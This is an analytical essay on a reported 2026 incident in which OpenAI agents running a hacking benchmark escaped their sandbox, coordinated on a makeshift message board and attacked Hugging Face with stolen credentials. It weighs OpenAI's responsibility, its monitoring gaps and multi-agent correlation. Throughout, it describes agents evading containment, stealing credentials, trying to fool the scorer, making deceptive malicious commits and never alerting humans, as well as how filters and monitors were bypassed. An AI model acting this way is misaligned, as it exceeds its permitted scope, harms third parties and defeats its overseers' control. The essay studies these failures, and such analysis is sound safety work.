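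Critics mostly argued that the imagery pulled attention away from OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who told Patel to "Stop anthropomorphizing" and blamed a race between AI companies that discourages spending on security. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said the story could distract people from OpenAI's "lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols". He also feared it could lead people to think AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights.

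Olson made the broadest case. She called "civilization" an example of "unspeak", the critic Steven Poole's term for words that build an unstated argument into a description. She added that "conspiring" and "rogue" make it easy to forget OpenAI's poor safeguards and the warning signs it had missed. She also objected to calling AI companies "labs", because the word suggests neutral science and hides the profit motive. She did not cite any experiments on whether such words change whom readers blame.

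This discipline is hard to keep, even for her. She opened by writing that OpenAI's agents "deceived their human overseers", which the published evidence doesn't support. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, when agents reasoned about faking their transcripts, the reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, and OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". Gizmodo's writer was more open about the problem and admitted using the words "groupthink" and "altruism" in earlier coverage of the attack.

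Patel replied in an addendum that he saw no value in avoiding the language of "intention, motivation, and collaboration" for behaviour like this. He said that if an alien species behaved the same way, he would call it a civilization. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that the behaviour was "impossible" to make sense of without such concepts, while Olson quoted him as writing "difficult". "Difficult" is easy to accept, because a description of 700 agents sharing stolen credentials would be awkward without the word "collaborated". "Impossible" is a much stronger claim, and even if it were true of "collaborated", it would not justify the phrase "brave comrades".

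Some descriptions fell between those of Patel and his critics. The writer Venkatesh Rao described the two poles of the dispute as an "autonomous machine civilization" and an ordinary security failure. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar wanted something closer to the crash reports of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and called Patel's phrase "giddy with excitement" "a tad dramatic". A dry style would remove the giddiness, but it would not settle who or what should be the subject of each sentence, since even a sentence as dry as "Workloads resumed" involves that choice.

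### One event, three subjects

The restart of the tests on 7 July shows how much depends on that choice. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff had found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. Two days later the hacking tests were running again. Here are three accurate ways to write this:

| Subject | Sentence | What a reader learns | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents | From 7 July, tens of thousands of agents worked on ExploitGym. | The size of the test and what the agents were working on | That people launched the test, and that agents had recently broken into the package service |
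| OpenAI | On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, two days after finding that agents had taken over its package service. | That people chose to continue after a serious warning | Which people chose, what they knew, and what the agents did next |
| No one | On 7 July, hacking tests resumed. | The date, and that the tests had stopped | Who restarted them, why they had stopped, and how large they were |

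All three forms appear in published accounts. OpenAI used the version without an actor in its technical report. In its summary, it wrote first that "cybersecurity evaluations resumed" and later that "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations", so it wasn't consistently hiding its role. Wijk and colleagues wrote that "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments". On his podcast, Patel asked Cotra about the day "when these agents are kicked off for evaluation", and she began her answer with "OpenAI kicks off tens of thousands of different agents".

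The version with OpenAI as the subject is the most informative about responsibility, but it can also mislead. Leaving out the repairs OpenAI made first, which included removing the shared login from new runs, makes the company look more reckless than it was.

"OpenAI" also refers to people who knew different things. One team noticed the message board in May, but the company says its leaders were still unaware of it in July. Saying what "OpenAI knew" obscures this difference, much as saying what "the swarm wanted" leaves out the agents that refused to take part.

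A fair account would say that OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with new restrictions on the package service, and that its agents got around them on 8 July. OpenAI is the right subject for the first clause because only its staff could approve the restart, and the agents are the right subject for the second because they found a new route to the internet without anyone at OpenAI telling them to or noticing.

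## Did OpenAI's own choices cause the incident?

OpenAI's own choices largely caused the incident. OpenAI picked the test, turned off the filters, connected its agents to a shared package service and restarted the runs after a break-in. Without those decisions, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face when and how they did. Salvaggio is right about this, though he overstates several of the facts he relies on.

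### Which safeguards were off

Salvaggio writes in the Cybernetic Forests essay that OpenAI turned off "all of the model's safety mechanisms". OpenAI ran this test without most of the kinds of protection that a model has when customers use it, but some remained in place.

OpenAI says the agents ran without filters to block dangerous hacking requests, product system prompts, or "auto-review". Product system prompts are standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, they tell the model to stay within bounds. In auto-review, another model checks an agent's riskier actions and either blocks them or asks the user.

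Wijk and colleagues concluded that neither model in the attack was a "helpful-only" version, which developers sometimes train without refusals to see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. The conclusion is firm for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but less firm for the internal research model, because OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about how the company had trained and used it.

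Even without the filters, the models showed some restraint from their training, though it was weak. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, notes that a model may still refuse because of its training. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 36 of the 898 tasks (4%) on safety grounds. In July, a few agents also declined to join the attack or objected to particular steps.

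OpenAI also had a good reason to turn off the filters, because a hacking test run with them on would mostly measure the filters. When Wang and colleagues switched them back on for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it made no progress towards a break-in. With the filters off, it completed 120 tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments without the filters, under programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved security researchers.

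This limits how much the missing filters can explain. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though they did not investigate this. But the filters would also have prevented most of the test. The missing system prompt matters more, because an instruction to leave other people's systems alone would not have stopped the agents from hacking the software they had been assigned.

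### The hundredfold drop

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. It compared the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt of a public product. With the product's set-up, the model attacked less than 1% as often as it did with the research prompts.

The behaviour nearly disappeared after OpenAI changed the instructions and software around the model. This is the best support for Salvaggio's view that people's choices shaped what the agents did. It also suggests that OpenAI could have switched off the filters and still kept most agents within bounds.

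But OpenAI published few details. It reports the result twice, once for ChatGPT and once for Codex, and calls the experiments preliminary only in the passage on Codex. It gives no starting rate, so the drop could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so an outsider can't tell which mattered. It says the tendency "can drop" by this much, which may describe its best result rather than a typical one.

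OpenAI does not name the models it tested. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that they were not available to the public. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped running the internal research model behind most of the attack, so the test may not have included it. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because it reassures customers about the products they pay for.

A hundredfold drop in the share of agents that attack outside systems matters less when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. For illustration, suppose that one agent in 100 would attack under the research set-up and one in 10,000 under the product's. A run of 20,000 agents would still produce two attackers on average. If the agents acted independently, the chance of at least one attacker would be about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). In July, one agent founded the main message board, and one agent found the Hugging Face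 credentials that it then shared with the rest. Better instructions would have lowered the risk, but OpenAI would still have needed strong containment.

OpenAI also tested auto-review on records of the July runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It might have flagged fewer if it had been running live, because the agents might well have tried to fool it. They had put days of work into fooling a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

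### Impossible tasks

Salvaggio is on firmer ground with the impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That share is about 4.2 times what an even spread would give. The contrast is greater for any single task. The 198 unsolved tasks account for 93% of those discussed, and the other 700 account for 7%, so the ratio between them is

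(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved.

Part of this gap reflects which agents were still running and able to post. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so agents with easy tasks finished, while those with impossible tasks kept looking for another way. Still, most agents with unsolved tasks never joined the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had a task that no model had solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so it can have included at most 27% of those 4,400.

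One reason some agents joined the board and others didn't was how long OpenAI let them work. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part, and it had given some agents far larger allowances than its public products offer. This was also OpenAI's decision, and Salvaggio does not mention it.

He calls the 198 tasks "effectively impossible", which goes slightly beyond the evidence. In May, the models Wang and colleagues tested had solved 239 tasks between them, leaving 659 (73%) unsolved. OpenAI's models later reduced that number to 198, and stronger models with more time may solve some of those as well.

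The benchmark's developers, however, estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, according to Wijk and colleagues. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had failed to solve. The two figures seem to conflict, because the models should have failed every impossible task.

The most likely explanation is that they measure different things. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible when an agent can't break in through the weakness it was assigned, even if it could get the flag through another one. In May, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them in the intended way. The benchmark uses a second model to catch such cases, but OpenAI did not run that check. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted, but if it treated every correct flag as a solution, some of its 700 "solved" tasks could be impossible by Wijk and colleagues' definition.

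The benchmark's developers collected real weaknesses from public records, and it is hard to tell whether a given weakness can be exploited. Nobody intended these tasks as a trap, but OpenAI had reason to know that some might be impossible. Wang and colleagues warned of this in their May paper, which was co-written by Eric Wallace, the OpenAI researcher who later spoke at Black Hat. The paper's academic authors designed the benchmark, while those from companies gave feedback, helped with access to models and assisted with some of the experiments.

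### "No way to quit"

Salvaggio also writes that the agents had "no way to quit". Taken literally, this is wrong, because they could end their runs by submitting an answer, and some considered whether to do so. In the May experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged that the weakness could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed per task.

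The agents had no way to stop that counted as doing well. Success on ExploitGym requires the flag, so an agent that correctly reports that its task can't be done gets the same result as one that simply fails. OpenAI comes close to Salvaggio's point in its technical report, calling these difficult tasks a significant factor in leading models to probe their sandboxes.

The correction changes the explanation somewhat, because the test alone might have accounted for the agents' persistence if they had been unable to stop. Other companies' models gave up on the same benchmark, while OpenAI's rarely did. This suggests that the persistence came partly from the models, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI's agents had much more time and ran under a different set-up. OpenAI had also trained the internal research model to persist. Salvaggio could accept all of this and still hold OpenAI responsible,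 since it chose both the training and the test.

### A door left open

When Salvaggio says that OpenAI "left a door open", he treats two problems with the package service as one. Agents could use the service to leave each other notes, which OpenAI's design allowed. They could also use it to reach the internet, but only because of flaws in the software.

OpenAI set up the service to limit the agents' outside access and make its systems more reliable. But it had large numbers of agents share one copy of the service and, until July, one login. Wijk and colleagues understood that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent could see what others had fetched and could leave files or folders where they would find them. OpenAI could have predicted this from how the service worked.

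Having such a service was not reckless in itself. Wang and colleagues also let agents install software through an intermediary, but only from a short list of approved sources. They said they restricted access for security and because of the risk that agents would cheat by searching the web. So in May the benchmark's developers had anticipated that agents might look for answers online, but not that they would break into another company to get them.

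The agents reached the internet in July through a flaw that OpenAI could not have patched because it didn't know about it. On 26 June, they had gained administrator rights over the service through another flaw that was new to OpenAI. After OpenAI closed that route, they found the second flaw and got out on 8 July. In its July disclosure, OpenAI called the second flaw a "zero-day" vulnerability, meaning one that the software's maker has had no chance to fix, and said it had reported the flaw to the maker.

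OpenAI could, however, have known that the service was a weak point. The flaw of 8 July was new, but agents had reached the internet through the same service as early as 26 May and again in June. OpenAI was also testing how well its models find unknown flaws, so it had particular reason not to rely on one piece of software having no such flaws.

The rebuilt service went online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day, so the repairs had some effect. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside web page. That was 47 hours after the rebuild, and about three hours after the earliest runs in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied began.

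"A door left open" fairly describes two other cases. In May, OpenAI gave some agents in unrelated research a separate web service with access to the internet. The agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository there. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents took over one of OpenAI's own machines through a Linux flaw that was already public.

### Monitoring and the restart

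Salvaggio's claim that OpenAI "didn't even monitor" the model is the least accurate of his claims about the company's conduct. OpenAI had tools watching its research systems, and its staff had several chances to act:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. | OpenAI's report describes no response. |
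| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | After the outage, staff found an unauthorised user and other signs that agents had administrator control of the package service. | OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and paused a number of tests. |
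| 7 July | The repairs were in place. | OpenAI approved the restart. |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity tied to the package service. | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs less than six hours later. |

The alert of 27 June is the most damaging entry. Axios reported that the staff who investigated it found agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff therefore knew that agents were using the board to get around OpenAI's controls, eleven days before the agents reached the internet again. Two days after the alert, agents were running their own commands on the package service, and they kept that access until 4 July.

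This also makes it less reassuring that, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the board in early July. The company had the information, but either it did not reach the people who needed it or they did not grasp its importance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This omission matters most for the on-call staff's decision on 27 June. They may have misjudged the danger, followed a rule that treated strange behaviour in a hacking test as normal, or not known that agents had gained administrator rights the day before. OpenAI also doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff were dealing with, so it is hard to say how much this one should have stood out.

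Salvaggio's claim comes closest to the truth for the period of the attack. OpenAI reports no alert of its own between 8 July, when agents reached the internet, and 19 July. Its security tools monitored networks and accounts, but nothing monitored the agents' chains of thought as they ran, although the agents wrote openly about cheating and about going beyond their task. OpenAI had used chain-of-thought monitoring before, mainly on its internal coding agents.

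Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, that he was "not really sure" why any leading AI company wouldn't monitor its agents' logs constantly, and called such monitoring "101 of agent monitoring". Delangue had reason to be critical, since OpenAI's agents had broken into his company. But OpenAI has since adopted roughly the practice he described, and aims to extend it to every run in which a model can use tools.

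### The seven billion logs

The essay also misstates the size of the record. Salvaggio says that the model produced enough text to generate "7 billion chat logs". He took the number from OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, where Wallace used it for the logs OpenAI had examined in its investigation. According to Forlini, Wallace said that OpenAI was using AI to scan records of its models' runs and other logs in its infrastructure, "including at this point over 7 billion logs we've looked at".

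Seven billion is therefore the number of records OpenAI searched for signs of trouble. That is about 100,000 times the number of messages and files the agents left on their main board. Many of the records may have had nothing to do with the attack, and Wallace did not suggest that they were all conversations.

Salvaggio's argument doesn't depend on this figure. He uses it to illustrate how often the model arrived at similar approaches, and the METR transcripts would have illustrated this equally well. But the error makes the agents' activity sound far larger than it was, even though he wrote the essay to argue against exaggeration.

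### Cause, foreseeability and fault

Salvaggio moves quickly from what OpenAI did to what it should have expected, and from there to blame. These need different evidence.

OpenAI's choices were fairly clearly a cause of the incident, by the common test of whether it would have happened without them. If each agent had had its own package service, the agents could not have used a shared one as a message board. If OpenAI had kept the tests paused, the July runs would not have begun.

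But many other things also count as causes under the same test. The makers of the package service had shipped it with flaws. Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials in public, and Hugging Face's servers had weaknesses. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, ran an application that required no login, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. The agents' own actions were also causes. OpenAI stands out because it controlled more of these conditions than anyone else, and because its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble.

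The attack on Hugging Face itself would have been hard to predict, but it was much easier to predict that agents would try to get out through the package service, because they had already done it. Agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, which were early signs that Hugging Face might be a target. But OpenAI pieced those events together later, and it has published nothing to show that its staff knew of them at the time.

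OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. The scale of what happened in July was unexpected, but the combination was not new. Agents stuck on tasks they could not complete had been probing the package service and leaving each other notes there since May.

OpenAI was at fault only if its people took less care than they should have, given what they knew at the time. Who should bear the moral or legal responsibility is a further question. Turning off the filters wasn't careless, because hacking tests require it, but it did oblige OpenAI to contain the agents more carefully. It also wasn't careless to be unaware of a new flaw in another company's software, though relying so heavily on that software comes closer to carelessness.

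The restart of 7 July is harder to judge. OpenAI had made real repairs, and the leaders responsible for incidents apparently did not understand what the message board meant. But staff had just found that agents had taken over a central service, and within days OpenAI launched tens of thousands more agents, some with enough budget to run for several days. A cautious company could have started with a small, closely monitored run.

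The case for fault is strongest for 27 June, when staff had established that an alert was real and understood much of what the agents were doing, but let them continue. OpenAI has since changed its rule for serious alerts and now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

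## Were 1,200 agents a group or one model run 1,200 times?

About 95% of the agents were runs of one model, and the agents also worked as a group. Salvaggio treats the shared model as a reason to doubt that they were a group. In the Cybernetic Forests essay he writes that after a certain point "additional agents duplicate each other, rather than diversify", and he warns against reading too much into words such as "coordinate". Research on language models supports much of what he says about duplication, but it doesn't show that duplicates can't coordinate.

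### Monoculture and the "hivemind"

Salvaggio calls the agents a kind of "algorithmic monoculture". The comparison is with farming, where one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when employers all screen applicants with the same algorithm, hiring can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own method. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) later put a limit on how much welfare such a hiring market can lose, and concluded that monoculture did not seem a grave risk there. Both papers are about separate organisations that choose the same tool, so they apply to OpenAI's agents only by analogy.

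*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which Salvaggio also mentions, is closer to his point. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot, gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, and had each model answer each question 50 times. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. The researchers turned the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar these were. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

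In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued that unrelated questions were too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. They found that answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and that 20 to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Answers in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these. They also reproduced the result for single models, with an average of 0.805. But nobody had measured how alike people's answers would be, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether the hivemind is real.

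Salvaggio's argument depends only on the result for single models, and most of that result still holds. The result for different models complicates his contrast between one model run 1,200 times and 1,200 different AI systems. If different models also give similar answers, 1,200 different systems might have behaved much alike too.

Prompts also affect how much a model's answers vary. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of variety within each model rose by 66%, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. OpenAI's agents had different tasks and read different messages, so they had more cause to diverge than 50 runs of a model on the same question.

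### How many independent agents is 1,200?

For agents to catch one another's mistakes, they must not all make the same ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies a formula that statisticians have used since the 1960s. If N agents give answers with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With no correlation, 1,200 agents count as 1,200. With a correlation of 0.1 they count as about 10, and with 0.5 they count as two. However many agents a company adds, the number can't exceed 1/ρ. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling and points out that giving the agents different prompts doesn't remove an error they all share.

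Researchers have often measured high correlations between agents' errors. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports on a team in which copies of a model played a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. Across six datasets, the correlation between any two roles' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98. Even at 0.29, 1,200 agents would be worth fewer than four independent ones. Mixing models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that different models' errors also correlate, and more so among capable models.

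Some of this correlation comes from hard questions, which almost everyone gets wrong, rather than from shared training. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates the two causes using the card game Hanabi. Copies of one model failed together far more often than independent players would. After the analysis adjusted for each case's difficulty, the excess disappeared for two smaller models, but copies of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected. Agents given impossible tasks on ExploitGym would also have failed together, regardless of who had trained them.

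The formula applies to averaging agents' answers or putting them to a vote. Hacking is different because one success is enough. A thousand near-duplicates can still search effectively if their attempts vary a little, even though combining their answers would help little.

### A rare mistake with and without a message board

If each of 1,200 runs has a 0.1% chance of doing something dangerous and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the runs are perfectly correlated, the chance is only 0.1%, but then all 1,200 do it.

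Both calculations assume that no run affects another, and a message board breaks that assumption. Let the runs start out independent, but let each of the others copy the first one with a probability of 90% after reading about it:

| | Chance that it happens at all | Runs involved if it does | Average number of runs involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 70% | About 2 | 1.2 |
| Perfectly correlated runs | 0.1% | 1,200 | 1.2 |
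| Independent runs with a message board | 70% | About 1,080 | About 750 |

With the board, the odds are high, as in the first case, and the reach is wide, as in the second. In his Cybernetic Forests essay, Salvaggio allows for runs that catch one another's mistakes and runs that all make the same one, but he doesn't consider that one agent might find something and tell the rest.

The attack on Hugging Face looked most like the third case. An agent called 38148c found the stolen credentials on 10 July and found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers early the next morning. Another agent repeated the attack and posted instructions. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%, according to Wijk and colleagues.

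Communication can spread both good and bad information. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that an agent with a correct step can explain it to others, who can check it. But *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that debating, or passing answers along a chain, often made agents' errors more correlated. Both effects appeared in July. Hacking techniques that worked spread quickly because agents could test them for themselves. Agents also spread the false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, which they could not easily test because a run ended when the agent submitted its answer.

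### Assignments, vetoes and a handover

Some agents did different jobs because other agents had asked them to, which their being the same model can't explain by itself. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the main board, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research, because runs of the same model don't share memories.

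PHASEONE[big] went on to send hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues checked a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine (30%) had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. They named an "owner" for a file, posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, and posted VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent checked how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and put up a backup copy when no one vetoed. The owner later thanked it and left the file alone. When an agent asked the board whether to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, another agent vetoed the idea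 as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it.

The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had overwritten its team's files despite a HOLD.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said that the agents "built an organization" with a "sprawling hierarchy". The assignments give this some support, but most messages were more ordinary. About 37,000 shared information or ideas and about 19,000 asked for something, while only about 3,800 were holds, vetoes, plans and the like. Much of the time, the board resembled a busy technical help forum more than an army, let alone one of Patel's "civilizations".

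### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments required an agent to put its own task at risk. On 9 July, an agent called 53927 agreed to try something that might permanently crash its environment, so that the others could learn whether the environment would restart. The agent never reported back, and its transcript ends just after the experiment. Other agents warned on the board against repeating the test.

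Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would save "hundreds". KAM1196A eventually wrote that it would keep its promise, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

Axios summed up such episodes as "They sacrificed their own." The volunteers often thought they had little to lose. Many had already seen a flag that the board had worked out by cheating, and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run early, but gave in after reasoning that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". In fact, OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted the flag, so some volunteers may have unknowingly given up a passing score.

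At least one of these experiments produced information that no agent could have learned alone. A dozen or more agents offered help to a volunteer called URI23816B, which left a script running when it submitted its answer. The script then posted part of the command that started the scorer to the board. An agent working alone would have finished its run by then.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents used the message board to reach several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. They add that this is hard to know without further experiments, and that the coordination may sometimes have distracted the agents. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer they imagined. The best test would be to run the same agents on the same tasks without a message board, but nobody has published such a test.

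### Signs of a single model

Other parts of the record fit Salvaggio's account better. Agents repeatedly came up with the same idea separately. PHASEONE10841 started the main message board without knowing that other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the main board, which no other agent ever used. About five hours later another agent created its own, apparently without having seen the first. A third agent later copied the practice, and this was the first clear case of copying.

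Wijk and colleagues also report that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. For example, PHASEONE10841's first message gave a task number and the words "no consumer, seek idea", meaning that no other part of the program used the faulty code's output. Other agents quickly worked out how to reply on the board. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they were runs of the same or similar models on similar tasks.

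The high rate of participation is weaker evidence of coordination than it appears. Over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined the attack, but some took part only briefly. The investigators had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could get more than one label. Of the 100, 97 were labelled as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but only 25 as following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, but if they are roughly right, most of the agents read the same news and drew the same conclusion, as one would expect from one model run many times.

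A search of about 1,300 transcripts also found no agent that tried to tell a human what was going on, and only between three and six that considered it. If each agent had had even a 0.5% chance of trying, independently of the others, the chance that none would try would have been about 0.15% (0.995¹³⁰⁰). Because the agents were so alike, running more than a thousand of them gave OpenAI little more chance of a report than running one would have.

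### How reliable were METR's AI readers?

The investigators got much of this evidence through GPT-5.6 Sol and warned, with good reason, that it might exaggerate the coordination. One of the AI readers missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran separate searches for large joint projects and for team structures, the two most relevant to this question, but did not have time to read much of the results.

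Using more copies of the same AI reader didn't reliably fix its mistakes. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader failed to make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had the board's approval. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that either reader was lying. Two runs of one model made the same kind of misjudgement, as one would expect if Salvaggio is right.

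The assignments, vetoes and replies are in the messages, many of which the investigators read themselves, so the evidence of coordination doesn't depend on the AI readers' judgement alone. Claims about how well the rules worked, how much the group achieved and why each agent joined are less secure because they rest more on the AI readers' summaries.

### Same model, real coordination

Runs of the same model can coordinate. Large databases often run copies of one program on many machines. The copies choose a leader, lock a record so that two machines don't change it at once, and take over when one of them fails. Engineers call this coordination without suggesting that the machines have minds. A HOLD on the message board worked much like a lock, except that the agents made up the rule themselves.

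The agents probably coordinated more easily because they were all runs of one model. They understood one another's shorthand and often had the same goal, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. Salvaggio is right that runs of the same model are bad at catching each other's mistakes, and that nothing these agents did required a shared mind. But the number of agents still matters once they can communicate. Without a message board, many of the agents would probably still have tried to cheat and a few might have reached the internet, but 700 of them would not have joined a single attack.

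## Do the agents' written thoughts show intentions?

The agents' written thoughts are good evidence of what they were trying to do, but not of whether they felt anything. Salvaggio, who is more sceptical, describes their reasoning in the Cybernetic Forests essay as "pathfinding through language generation", a product of how OpenAI trained the model. His account of the training is broadly right, but he gets some details wrong, and those details affect whether it makes sense to say that the agents had goals.

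### From likely text to text that scores

A language model works by next-token prediction. It reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces all of an agent's thoughts, commands and notes to other agents.

The models in the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper had learned almost entirely from existing text, so their probabilities were estimates of what a person would write next.

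Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes these probabilities. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a question whose answer a program can check.
2. The model writes several answers, usually with pages of working.
3. The program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The developer's software adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.
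5. The cycle starts again with new questions.

The aim is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, D(x) is how often question x comes up, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, and r is the reward. If every reward is 0 or 1, J is the model's average pass rate.

Suppose the model tries a question eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each pass counts as +0.75 and each fail as −0.25, and training uses that score to make the answer's tokens more or less likely, with the same weight on every token. A useless remark in a successful answer therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Salvaggio writes that engineers reward "words that reliably lead to those answers", but this method doesn't pick out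 particular words.

The method doesn't need a theory about how people reason, though he also says it is based on one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with checkable rewards and no human examples of reasoning. The model still learned to write out long reasoning.

The same arithmetic makes tasks with no honest solution dangerous in training, because stealing the answer is the only thing the model can learn from them. If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing. If one attempt steals the answer and the checker accepts it, that attempt counts as +0.875 and the seven honest ones as −0.125.

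RLVR also makes the parrot comparison less apt. A model training on hacking tasks gets no reward for a command that merely looks plausible. It has to extract the flag from the target program. This doesn't prove that the model understands the program, but training does tie the model's text to how the program behaves, not just to other text.

### Is "perhaps" a high-entropy token?

Salvaggio treats "perhaps" as a high-entropy token, but entropy belongs to the choice at a given position, not to the word. If a model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, the entropy there is 1 bit. If it gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is

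−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

A model can write the same word when entropy is low or high. When an agent copies a message containing "perhaps", the word is almost certain and the entropy is close to zero. When "yes" and "nope" are about equally likely, the entropy is about 1 bit, even though Salvaggio gives "nope" as an example of a word that closes off paths. He is describing how uncertain the model is after it writes a word, whereas researchers usually measure how uncertain it was when it chose the word.

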